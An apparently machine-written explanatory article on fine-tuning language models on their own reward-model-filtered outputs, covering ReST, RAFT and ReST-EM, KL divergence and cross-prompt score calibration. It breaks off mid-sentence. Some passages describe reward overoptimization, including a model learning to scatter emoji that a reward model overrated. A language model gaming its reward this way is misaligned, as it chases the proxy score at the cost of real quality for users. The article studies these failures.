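# Training a language model on its own outputs filtered by reward-model score

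## What it means to train a model on its own best-scored outputs

Training a language model on its own best-scored outputs is a way to improve the model without paying people to write new examples. A developer collects responses from the model, scores each one with a second model, and trains the first model on the highest-scoring ones. This is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The developer can do it once or repeat it, using each new version of the model to generate responses for training the next.

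Suppose a chat service logs a million of its replies to users, along with the conversations they belong to. A reward model, a model trained to rate responses, scores each of these logged outputs. The developer keeps the 100,000 highest-scoring replies and discards the rest, so the keep rate is one tenth. The developer then fine-tunes the chat model on the kept replies, releases the new version to users and starts logging again. One pass through these steps is a round. The version that existed before the first round is the base model, and later drift is measured against it.

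*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the procedure in a couple of dozen lines of code. The program draws 16 candidate responses to each prompt, keeps the best one if its score clears a threshold, and fine-tunes the model for two passes over the kept responses. The code covers a single round, and repeating it from the first step with the updated model appears only as a one-line comment at the end.

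### The model, the imitation and the score

A language model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words (*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2025). To generate a response, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same prompt can lead to many different replies, some better than others. Training on the best-scored outputs depends on this variation, because a developer can't select better replies if the model always gives the same one.

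Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples by adjusting its parameters so that each example response becomes more probable after its prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning does not distinguish better responses from worse ones, so everything in a kept reply becomes more likely, including its length, phrasing and mistakes.

Fine-tuning on a fair, unfiltered sample of the model's own outputs would not change the model on average, since it already produces that distribution. All the new information comes from the filter. The exercises in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* apply this point by pairing each run that selects by score with one that selects at random. If selecting by score does not beat selecting at random, either the reward model or the pool of responses is providing no useful signal.

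Developers usually train the reward model on comparisons. A person sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better. To turn such choices into scores, the developer assumes a formula that goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

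When two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, as Lambert describes. Training adjusts it to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, using −ln P(preferred over rejected) as the loss for each comparison. If the reward model scores answer A one point above answer B, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, in which case training narrows the gap or reverses it. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this loss the default objective for reward models built from pairwise preferences. *Helios* (2025), a language model for the energy sector, is a recent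 example of the full process. A reward model trained on pairs ranks candidate answers, and the top few become fine-tuning data.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons provide no direct evidence on whether a good answer to a tax question should score higher than a good limerick. This is a problem for the chat service, because sorting a million logged replies into one list ranks responses to different prompts against each other.

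### Distance from the base model, and overoptimization

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far training has moved the model. Suppose that for some prompt the base model gives a short reply half the time and a long reply the other half. The reward model prefers the long one, and after a round of fine-tuning the new model gives it 90% of the time. For each reply, take the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then average, using the new probabilities as weights:

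KL(new ‖ base) = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

The nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. The result is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping the two models changes the result to 0.511 nats, so a figure is meaningful only if its direction is given.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the KL divergence from the new model to the initial one to track how much a model had been optimized. They warned against using it to compare different training methods, because changes unrelated to the score can increase KL divergence without increasing reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

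Distance is worth tracking because the score is only a proxy for true quality, meaning replies that are correct, useful and honest. Nobody can measure true quality directly for a million replies, and even experiments need something to represent it, such as a human rating, a checked outcome or a larger "gold" reward model. Overoptimization means selecting so hard on the score that true quality falls while the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured this effect and use answer length to illustrate it. Suppose the longer answer was always the better one in the comparisons used to train the reward model. The reward model will then rate length highly everywhere. Gentle selection on its scores favours fuller answers, which benefits users, but severe selection favours answers longer than any in the comparisons, at lengths where adding more no longer improves the answer.

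Overoptimization is different from overfitting, as Lambert points out. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model gets better at earning high scores, even on new prompts, and the problem is what the score measures. A developer who checks the average score on held-out prompts will therefore catch overfitting but can miss overoptimization.

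The general form of this problem is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he wrote, about British monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Where the method came from

The idea of training a model on its own selected outputs is much older than language models. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, describe the version used in classification as one of the earliest approaches to learning from partly labelled data. A classifier learns from a small labelled set, then labels other examples. The developer adds the most confidently labelled of these to the training set and trains a new classifier on the enlarged set. Selection is essential here too, because a classifier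 that accepted all its own labels at once would perform the same as before.

Practitioners of self-training also had to choose how confident the model must be in a label before accepting it. A low threshold lets in wrong labels, while a very high one relies heavily on a confidence measure that may be biased because it came from a small labelled sample. One variant instead accepts the most confident examples up to a set proportion, which rises each round until it reaches half. Amini and colleagues also report the characteristic failure of self-training, in which early labelling mistakes enter the training set and produce more mistakes.

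The second ancestor of this method is expert iteration, which came from game playing. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied it to the board game Hex. The "expert" is a slow search program that simulates thousands of continuations before each move. The "apprentice" is a fast neural network that learns to imitate the expert's moves. The expert then uses the improved apprentice to choose which continuations to explore. This makes the expert stronger, and the apprentice imitates it again.

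That feedback made the search much stronger. A search guided by the apprentice beat the plain search in 97% of games, whereas a plain search with twice as many simulations beat the original in only 56%. The final program, which started with no knowledge of strategy, defeated MoHex 1.0, a former Olympiad champion. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) recounts that AlphaZero used the same cycle to reach superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi.

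Anthony and colleagues note that the speed of learning depends on how much better the expert is than the current apprentice and how closely the new apprentice comes to match the expert. Both factors also apply to the chat service, where the "expert" is the chat model plus the filter. This expert's advantage depends on how strict the filter is, and fine-tuning determines how much of that advantage the next version keeps. The scoring is different, however. The rules of Hex define who has won, so optimization can't find a position that they score wrongly, but it may find responses that a reward model scores wrongly.

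For language models, the loop first became established on problems whose answers could be checked. In *STaR* (2022), a model works through problems step by step, and the developer fine-tunes it on the solutions that reached the right answer. For problems it got wrong, the developer gives the model the correct answer, has it write reasoning that leads to that answer, and adds those solutions to the training set. Then the process repeats. The method needs a model that already succeeds more often than chance, and GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions were also a problem, because a model can guess the right answer and its poor reasoning then passes the filter.

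Replacing the answer check with a reward model extended the method to open-ended conversation. Lambert lists WebGPT, Anthropic's early assistant and Llama 2 among the systems that used it, and RAFT and ReST were early named versions. The name "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where it means drawing samples from an easy distribution and rejecting some so that the rest follow the desired one. Lambert calls the method one of the most widely used and least documented in the field, with no standard implementation.

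The method is still used in 2026, often as one stage among several. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for robots and other physical agents that was trained this way between two phases of reinforcement learning. Its developers sampled four attempts at each query, filtered them for correct answers and other qualities, and kept about a million examples. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports two rounds on language agents, with outputs filtered by checkable criteria. On 200 test scenarios, success rose from 69.5% to 74.5% in streaming mode and from 51.5% to 68.5% in turn-based mode. In a larger test of 448 scenarios, both rounds again beat the starting model, but the first round did better than the second in streaming mode.

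### How it differs from online reinforcement learning

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the training data are complete before the update begins. In online reinforcement learning, the main alternative, the model produces a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, training adjusts the model slightly, and the adjusted model produces the next batch, so scores and outputs influence each other throughout. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), which concerns recommendation lists, provides a simple example of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A frozen model made eight attempts at each of about 6,000 prompts, and an automatic check kept at most one attempt per prompt. This left the smaller of two models with 1,940 training examples, covering 32% of the prompts, and coverage dropped sharply as the lists to be ranked grew longer. The filter had changed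 the mix of tasks as well as the quality of the answers, and because the dataset was fixed, the developers could see this before training.

Online methods also commonly lower the probability of low-scoring responses, while the chat service deletes its 900,000 rejected replies. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains why deletion makes training stable. The probability of a good response cannot rise above one, so the objective has an upper limit when training uses only good responses. Training on bad responses can lower their log-probability without limit.

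Training only on the best-scored outputs appears to make a model's outputs less varied. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared training only on correct answers with other methods, using mathematics problems and a 7-billion-parameter model that began at 23.6% average accuracy. Training only on correct answers raised accuracy to 52.3%. PPO, a standard online algorithm, reached 52.5%, and GRPO, which was used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, reached 56.3%. The correct-answers-only method improved fastest at first, but then its outputs became less varied, leaving it less to explore, and GRPO overtook it. These runs collected new answers every 1,024 prompts, so they are much closer to online training than a service that updates after a million logged replies. They also used an automatic checker, so they provide little evidence about errors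 in a learned reward model.

Online training on human preferences usually penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. It maximizes the expected score minus β × KL(current ‖ starting model), and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began, as Lambert explains. Basic rejection-sampling fine-tuning has no such penalty. Within a single round, the model is still loosely restrained because every kept reply came from the current model. But in the next round, the current model has already moved away from the starting model. It is uncertain how much the missing penalty matters. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping the training early, though they suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings.

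A developer who doesn't constrain the model to stay close to the base model can still choose a mild filter. Suppose the developer keeps the higher-scoring half of the replies to each prompt and repeats this for ten rounds. If fine-tuning copied the kept replies perfectly and the reward model never changed, the tenth version would give only replies from about the top thousandth of the base model's range, the same result as a single round that kept one reply in a thousand. Real rounds differ because imitation is inexact, each new version produces replies that the base model almost never would, and the developer can look at the results and retrain the reward model between rounds. Some of these differences could make repetition safer than one severe cut, and others could make it worse, so it remains unclear whether a mild filter applied many times does the same harm as a severe filter applied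 once.

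## Choosing which outputs to keep

After the reward model has scored a batch of outputs, the developer needs a rule for deciding which ones enter training. There are four common rules:

- Threshold filtering keeps every output whose score exceeds a set value.
- A top-fraction rule sorts all the outputs into one list, regardless of which prompt they answer, and keeps a set share from the top.
- Best-of-n draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.
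- Best-of-n with a minimum score works the same way, but drops a prompt altogether if its best response scores too low.

### Four rules applied to the same scores

Suppose a model gives three responses to each of four prompts, and a reward model scores them from 0 to 1.

| Prompt | Response | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Top third | Best of 3 | Best of 3, minimum 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank-you note | A | 0.95 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
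| | B | 0.90 | keep | keep | | |
| | C | 0.85 | keep | keep | | |
| Soup recipe | A | 0.82 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| | B | 0.60 | keep | | | |
| | C | 0.40 | | | | |
| Tax question | A | 0.65 | keep | | keep | keep |
| | B | 0.55 | keep | | | |
| | C | 0.30 | | | | |
| Contract dispute | A | 0.35 | | | keep | |
| | B | 0.20 | | | | |
| | C | 0.10 | | | | |

The threshold keeps seven rows. The top-third rule and best-of-3 each keep four, but they agree on only two. The top-third rule fills the training set with thank-you notes and leaves out tax and contracts. Best-of-3 covers every prompt, but it keeps a contract answer that scored 0.35 and discards a thank-you note that scored 0.90. Adding a minimum score removes the contract answer and leaves three rows. Lambert's textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling* shows similarly uneven coverage with twenty scores, where the five best overall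 include two responses to one prompt and none to another.

Which result is better depends on why the answer scored 0.35. The answer may be bad, or the reward model may give lower scores to answers to contract questions. Scores are hard to compare across prompts, which favours best-of-n. But a service that logs one reply per prompt can't use best-of-n unless it generates extra responses.

A change in the reward model also affects the rules differently. If retraining it lowers every score by 0.1, the threshold of 0.5 keeps five rows instead of seven, while the top-third rule and plain best-of-3 keep the same rows as before. A fixed threshold also becomes less selective as the language model improves, because more of its outputs score above it.

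### ReST: sampling once and filtering several times

In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) dealt with this leniency by raising the threshold during training. They worked on machine translation, starting from a model trained on human translations. ReST has an outer loop and an inner loop.

In the outer loop, called the Grow step, the current model generates 100 translations of each source sentence in a German–English dataset and 25 of each in a much larger Chinese–English one. The developers add these to the original human translations, and a reward model scores the whole pool.

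The inner loop is the Improve step. It uses a filter function that takes a source sentence x, a translation y and a threshold τ:

F(x, y; τ) = 1 if the score of y exceeds τ, and 0 otherwise

Fine-tuning then minimizes the average of F × L over the pool, where L is the ordinary imitation loss, so a translation with F = 0 has no effect. When the model stops improving, the developers raise τ, filter the same pool again and continue training the same model. They scaled the scores to between 0 and 1 and took the thresholds from the sequence 0.0 (which admits the full pool), 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. They checked that 0.7 was at least the pool's average score, so everything that passed was better than the model's typical output.

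Each increase in the threshold leaves better data but less of it. In the table above, thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 would each keep four rows, 0.9 would keep one and 0.95 none. Language models quickly overfit small datasets, so Gulcehre and colleagues lowered the learning rate at each Improve step. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so they reused the samples from each Grow step for up to five Improve steps. On German–English, training on the unfiltered pool gave an average reward-model score of 71.9 out of 100, and four Improve steps on that pool raised it to 77.8. These scores don't show how much the translations improved for a human reader.

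Using one score threshold for all sentences can remove every translation of a difficult sentence. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore also tried keeping the top few per cent of translations for each sentence. The results were similar, and the gains flattened once the filter was stricter than the 90th percentile.

### RAFT and ReST-EM

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) appeared a few months before ReST. Gulcehre and colleagues describe it as a special case of ReST, with one Improve step per Grow step and a threshold at a fixed quantile of the current scores. For example, if RAFT always keeps the top-scoring eighth of outputs, the threshold moves with the scores.

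Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) mostly used best-of-n in *RAFT*. They took 2,048 prompts, generated 8, 16 or 32 responses to each, and fine-tuned the current model for two passes on the best response to each prompt before drawing new prompts. Their "global ranking" variant generates one response per prompt and keeps the highest-scoring fraction of the whole batch. It needs fewer samples, but they avoided it because they considered scores for different prompts incomparable.

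Ranking within a prompt also protects against some reward-model errors. If the reward model adds 0.3 to the score of every response to a prompt, their order doesn't change. Dong and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the scores, in one case with a bias shared by all responses to a prompt, and RAFT's training stayed close to the noiseless run. Ranking doesn't help when the error favours some responses to a prompt over others. One of their earlier reward models scored emoji and the # sign too highly, and the language model soon began putting them in random places. The developers noticed that the filtered data had become less varied, and added a step that cleaned or deleted the affected samples.

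ReST-EM replaces the reward model's score with a right-or-wrong check. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) used it on mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with test cases. Every score is 0 or 1, so raising the threshold between 0 and 1 would not change which solutions are kept. Each round has one generation step and one fine-tuning step, and fine-tuning always starts from the base model.

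The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is the solution that leads to success. The aim is to raise the probability of success on a problem x:

P(success | x) = sum over all solutions y of p(y | x) × r(x, y)

where p is the language model's probability and r is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody can list every possible solution, so the method alternates between two steps. The E-step holds the model fixed and works out how its successful solutions are distributed. The M-step adjusts the model to match that distribution.

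Suppose the model solves a problem by algebra 10% of the time and by trial and error 30%, and fails otherwise. The E-step removes the failures and rescales the rest to 25% algebra and 75% trial and error. The M-step is ordinary fine-tuning on samples from this distribution. Trial and error remains three times as common as algebra because the check treats all correct solutions alike.

If the sampling and training steps were both exact, a lower bound on the logarithm of the success probability would never fall from one round to the next. In practice, the developer has a limited sample and the model fits it imperfectly, so this guarantee may not hold. If a reward model replaces the answer check, even exact steps would guarantee this only for the probability of passing the filter, and true quality could still fall.

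*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes the same fine-tuning step as minimizing the KL divergence from the filtered distribution to the model. It also notes that the method is limited in practice because all the samples come from the base model, and the filter may reject many of them. If the base model produced a correct algebraic solution only once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 32 would almost certainly not contain one.

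### Why filtering resembles a policy-gradient step

Policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO and GRPO, change a model's parameters in the direction that raises its expected reward. The simplest version, REINFORCE, computes that direction as

average over the model's outputs of r(x, y) × ∇ log p(y | x)

where ∇ log p(y | x) is the parameter change that makes output y more likely. If the reward is 1 for outputs that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, the rejected outputs drop out of the sum. Say 250 of 1,000 outputs pass. REINFORCE adds up 250 terms and divides by 1,000. Fine-tuning on the kept outputs adds up the same 250 terms and divides by 250. The direction is the same and the step is four times as long, which the developer can offset with a lower learning rate. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves the general result: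 the two gradients differ only by a factor of one over the success rate.

The match is exact only for the first step. After that, the model has changed but the batch still comes from the old model. A policy-gradient method would have to reweight each output by u, the new model's probability of producing it divided by the old model's. Fine-tuning leaves the weights alone. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it still maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* gives a short proof, which uses the fact that u is never less than 1 + ln u:

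pass rate of the new model = average over old outputs of r × u ≥ average over old outputs of r × (1 + ln u)

Apart from terms that training can't change, the right-hand side is the fine-tuning objective. At the start, u is 1 and the two sides are equal. For an output that has become twice as likely, the true contribution is 2 and the bound gives 1.69. For one that has become five times as likely, the true contribution is 5 and the bound gives 2.61. Raising the bound is therefore a good way to raise the pass rate while the model is close to the starting model, but it works less well as the model moves further away.

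*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* gives a different reason for using old samples. Fine-tuning aims at a fixed target, the old model's successful outputs, and samples from the old model define that target. Both accounts are correct, and together they explain why repeated passes over one batch can improve the model only so far. With enough passes, the model reproduces the filtered distribution, and to improve it further the developer must filter more strictly or sample again.

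### What discarding the other outputs costs

Turning a score into "keep" or "reject" discards the differences between the outputs that pass. With a threshold of 0.5, a reply that scored 0.55 counts as much as one that scored 0.95. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that fine-tuning also ignores how unexpected a success was. Policy-gradient methods usually account for this by subtracting a baseline, the reward the model would typically get on that prompt, so that an unexpected success counts for more than a routine one. Fine-tuning has a baseline of zero and gives every example a weight of 1.

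Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in seven of eight attempts and a hard one in one of eight. Subtracting each question's average reward as a baseline gives a correct answer to the easy question a weight of 0.125 and a correct answer to the hard one a weight of 0.875. If the developer instead keeps all correct answers with a weight of 1, the easy question supplies seven times as many examples as the hard one. Singh and colleagues limited this imbalance by keeping at most ten solutions per problem.

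Rejected outputs also show how a model fails. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) examined the wrong answers of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The model rarely failed on some problems, and its wrong answers to those were all different, while on others it failed often and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time, which suggests a specific misconception. A filter that keeps only correct solutions discards this information.

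Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, tested whether it helps to train on wrong answers as well as correct ones. They generated eight answers to each of several thousand mathematics problems, then trained one copy of the model on only the correct answers and another on all of them, with a reward of +1 for correct answers and −0.2 for wrong ones. To stop the penalty from growing without limit, they applied it to the probability of a wrong answer instead of its logarithm. Average accuracy was two to four percentage points higher with all the answers than with only the correct ones in five of six comparisons, and 11.4 points higher in the other. The 11.4-point gain is probably partly due to a weak baseline, since training on only the correct answers brought the model to 25.6% in that comparison but 35.9% with a different problem set. The two methods also used different learning rates, so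 the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the wrong answers.

A failed attempt at a long task may contain many good steps. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained software agents on attempts to fix bugs. When they discarded failed attempts, training improved the rate of solved tasks by 2.4%. When they kept failed attempts but excluded from the training loss the steps that a second model judged wrong, the rate improved by 3.7%, to 32.2%. The bad steps stayed in the text the agent read, so it could learn to recover from them without learning to produce them.

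Other results suggest that training on failures is less useful than it seems. In 2023, ReST scored 77.8 on German–English translation, against 71.6 for PPO with a similar amount of data. In the mathematics experiments by Xiong and colleagues, plain RAFT reached 25.9% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, while REINFORCE, which also trained on wrong answers, reached 24.2%. REINFORCE improved most when the researchers removed prompts on which every response was wrong. GRPO reached 28.4%, and they concluded that most of its advantage over REINFORCE came from ignoring such prompts automatically. Training on wrong answers did help keep the outputs varied.

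*ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) uses the filter to choose starting points for online training. It generates several solutions to each programming problem and sets aside the original prompt if their scores barely vary, since GRPO learns from differences between scores. It then applies best-of-n with a minimum score. During training, the model writes new endings to the first few lines of the winning solution instead of imitating it, and GRPO scores and compares these endings. The method favours short openings, which leave more of the solution for the model to write. This avoids copying the winner's flaws wholesale, but it requires the online training that a simple filter was meant to avoid.

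### Setting n, the keep rate, the number of passes and the human share

A large n is most useful when successes are rare. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 19% with four attempts, 34% with eight and 81% with 32. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) criticizes the usual practice because hard prompts may need many samples before one passes. Developers often use a small n and handle the failures separately. *Aryabhata* (2025), a model for an Indian entrance exam, used four attempts per question, trained on the easiest questions first and saved those with no correct attempt for reinforcement learning.

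Sampling more responses per prompt (a larger n) never lowers the highest reward-model score among them, but the gains diminish. Dong and colleagues derived a limit on the gain that grows with the square root of ln n, so going from 8 responses to 32 raises the limit by only 29%. In their experiments, the average score started at 0.77 and ended at 2.18 with 8 responses, 2.25 with 16 and 2.33 with 32. Total training time rose only from about five hours to seven, partly because the runs with more responses needed fewer rounds. Human judges preferred the 32-response model on 40 of 100 prompts and the 8-response model on 24, with 36 ties. A larger n also lets the developer sample at a higher temperature, which makes outputs more varied, and still find a high-scoring response.

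If the developer keeps one response per prompt, n determines the keep rate. The response kept need not be the best one. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* kept the first attempt that passed its check, which avoids ranking the passing attempts by a score that may be wrong. With a right-or-wrong check, the keep rate depends largely on how hard the prompts are. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the same model passed on 66% of its attempts at one problem set and 35% at another. Loosening the filter gives more data and a wider range of prompts, but the data is less clean. *EvolveSearch* (2025), which trains search agents, puts quantity first. It applies a reward threshold, keeps one attempt per query, and adds attempts from earlier rounds to those from the current one.

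Making more passes over a batch gets more training out of samples that take a lot of compute to generate, but it risks overfitting and moves the model away from the policy that produced them. Xiong and colleagues corrected for that drift by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one and clipping extreme ratios. On their 7-billion-parameter model, this raised RAFT's accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, almost to GRPO's level. Reweighting without clipping did worse than no correction, so a developer who can't implement both is probably better off making fewer passes.

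There is less agreement about whether to keep human-written data. ReST keeps it so that the model doesn't diverge, though with 100 samples per sentence the human translations make up only about 1% of the pool before filtering. ReST-EM leaves it out. On about 5,000 mathematics questions with one solution each, Singh and colleagues found that training on the model's own correct solutions beat training on human-written ones, perhaps because the model's solutions were closer to what it would naturally write. Recent agent projects tend to keep old data and retrain from an earlier checkpoint. *CUA-Master* (2026), for agents that operate a computer, adds each round's verified examples to the original training set and restarts from the same base checkpoint. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* also retrains from a clean pre-training checkpoint.

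These projects can check their answers more directly than a chat service can. In open-ended conversation, there is more reason to keep some human-written replies in the training data, because they don't depend on the reward model's judgement. This is true only if they bypass the score filter. ReST applies its threshold to human translations too, so if the reward model scored plain human writing too low, the filter would remove it along with the bad samples.

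## Applying the filter to real user traffic

ReST and RAFT begin with a fixed list of prompts, and the developer generates as many responses to each as the budget allows. In the logs of a deployed service, by contrast, each prompt is a whole conversation up to the user's latest message, and it comes with one response, from whichever version of the model was live at the time. Sometimes the log also includes what the user did next, such as tapping a thumbs-up, asking for a correction or leaving.

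With only one response per prompt, the developer can filter the logged replies across prompts, using a threshold or a top-fraction rule. Alternatively, the developer can take only the prompts from the log, generate several new responses to each conversation, and keep the best. The second method takes far more compute and loses the user's reaction, which was to the old reply, but it compares only responses to the same prompt.

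### Why scores for different prompts are not comparable

Filtering across prompts works as intended only if a score of 2 means the same thing for every prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss does not ensure this. If a person prefers response A to response B for prompt x, it can be written as

loss = ln(1 + exp(r(x, B) − r(x, A)))

where r is the reward model's score. Now add a constant c(x) to every score for this prompt. The constant can be any number, and it can differ from one prompt to the next. The difference in the formula becomes (r(x, B) + c(x)) − (r(x, A) + c(x)), and c(x) cancels out. The loss is the same as before, so the comparisons don't favour one value of c(x) over another. Two reward models could fit them equally well even if one of them scored every medical answer five points lower than the other did. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a language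 model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, proves the same result for rankings of any number of responses.

When average scores differ between topics, filtering can greatly change the mix of topics in the data. Suppose half of a service's logged conversations are small talk and half are medical questions. Reply scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 2 for small talk and 0 for medical questions. If the developer sets the threshold at 2, half of the small-talk replies pass, but only 2.3% of the medical replies do, because they must score two standard deviations above their average. Out of 1,000 replies of each kind, the filter keeps 500 and 23, so an even mix becomes about 96% small talk and 4% medical. Raising the threshold to 3 skews the mix further, to more than 99% small talk.

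Subtracting 2 from every small-talk score would restore the even mix, and the adjusted reward model would fit the training comparisons equally well. The developer therefore can't determine from the comparisons whether the small-talk replies really were better.

Real reward models behave differently from prompt to prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) tested one trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, using 100 responses to each of ten prompts. A calibrated score would match the response's rank among the 100. For most prompts the scores did not match the ranks, and the size of the mismatch varied with the prompt.

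In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) chose a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a dataset of responses with human ratings. On the other half, the same threshold kept between 26% and 35%. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, it kept between 46% and 60% for five of the six reward models they tested. A developer who sets a threshold on one month's traffic could get a very different amount of data from the next month's.

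One way to remove c(x) is to generate a few reference responses to each prompt and subtract their average score, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that this made the selection worse. When they kept the top 30% of HelpSteer responses by raw score, the average human rating was between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting the averages lowered those ratings by 0.07 to 0.33 points, depending on the reward model. Some prompts in HelpSteer have better responses than others, and the raw scores partly reflected this. Mathematically, c(x) could be anything, but a single network scores every prompt, and it apparently learns something about absolute quality.

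Raw scores are therefore better than the theory alone suggests, but they also vary between prompts when quality doesn't. On HelpSteer2, human ratings showed essentially no consistent difference between prompts, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the reward models' scores. A chat service also needs training data that helps with hard questions, and a training set full of easy questions with good answers would get a high average rating but do little for the hard ones. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no difference between models fine-tuned on data chosen with and without the subtraction.

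The problem can also be fixed when training the reward model. If people rate responses on a scale and the reward model learns to predict the ratings, adding a constant to its scores makes the predictions worse, so training does determine c(x). Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical reward models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the responses selected by the model with the target were rated 0.12 points higher, but that model was slightly less accurate at ordering responses to the same prompt (75.3% against 76.1%). Common reward-model benchmarks test only this kind of ordering, so the model that was worse at filtering across prompts would have scored higher on them.

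Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, propose changing the comparisons instead. They argue that the theory doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt, and that comparing responses to different prompts can be more informative. Such comparisons would provide the missing evidence about c(x), although people may find them hard to make. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) aims for scores that work as probabilities, so that about 80% of the responses with a score of 0.8 are correct. This works better for questions with right answers than for conversation.

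### How much of the selection goes into choosing prompts

KL divergence provides a way to measure how much of a filter's effect is on the mix of prompts and how much is on the quality of the replies. Let p be the distribution of prompts and replies in the log, and q the distribution of those that the filter keeps. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the distance between them into two parts:

KL(q(x, y) ‖ p(x, y)) = KL(q(x) ‖ p(x)) + average over kept prompts of KL(q(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

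The left-hand side is the total amount of selection. For a filter that keeps or rejects each reply, it equals ln(1 / keep rate), because filtering multiplies each kept reply's share of the data by 1 / keep rate. A service that keeps one reply in ten applies ln 10 = 2.30 nats of selection. The first term on the right measures how much the filter changed the mix of prompts, and the second measures how much it changed the replies to a given prompt.

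In the small-talk example, we can treat each kind of conversation as a single prompt. The filter keeps 26.1% of all replies, which amounts to 1.34 nats of selection. The shift from an even mix to 96% small talk accounts for 0.51 nats, more than a third of the total, and the other 0.83 went into picking higher-scoring replies.

Fine-tuning on replies changes how the model responds to prompts but not which prompts users send, so the 0.51 nats of selection that changed the mix of prompts don't directly improve any reply. The new mix can still do harm, because it has 22 small-talk examples for every medical one and the same parameters produce both kinds of answer. If the score depended only on the prompt, keeping the top tenth would still count as 2.30 nats of selection, but on average the model would learn no more from the kept replies than from unfiltered ones.

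Plain best-of-n keeps one response to every prompt, so the first term is zero. Adding a minimum score makes that term positive again if it removes any prompts.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's character model

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta applied this kind of filter to live traffic. The model runs the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta completed 15 versions between March 2024 and March 2025. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight served the public. Meta's aim throughout was to make conversations more engaging.

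At the start of each cycle, the developers remove logged conversations that fail privacy or safety checks, then discard near-duplicate prompts. Next, they adjust the mix so that at least 10% of the samples are the first turn of a conversation and no character supplies more than 3%. They also match the spread of languages, conversation lengths and user purposes either to the original traffic or to targets they have set. In chain-rule terms, they choose the mix of prompts themselves instead of letting reward-model scores determine it.

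Next, annotators pick the more engaging response in each pair, and the developers train Bradley–Terry reward models on these choices. The developers leave out some pairs based on differences in length or emoji count, so that the reward models don't learn to rely on such features.

The filter itself uses new responses, not the replies that users saw. For each logged conversation, the program

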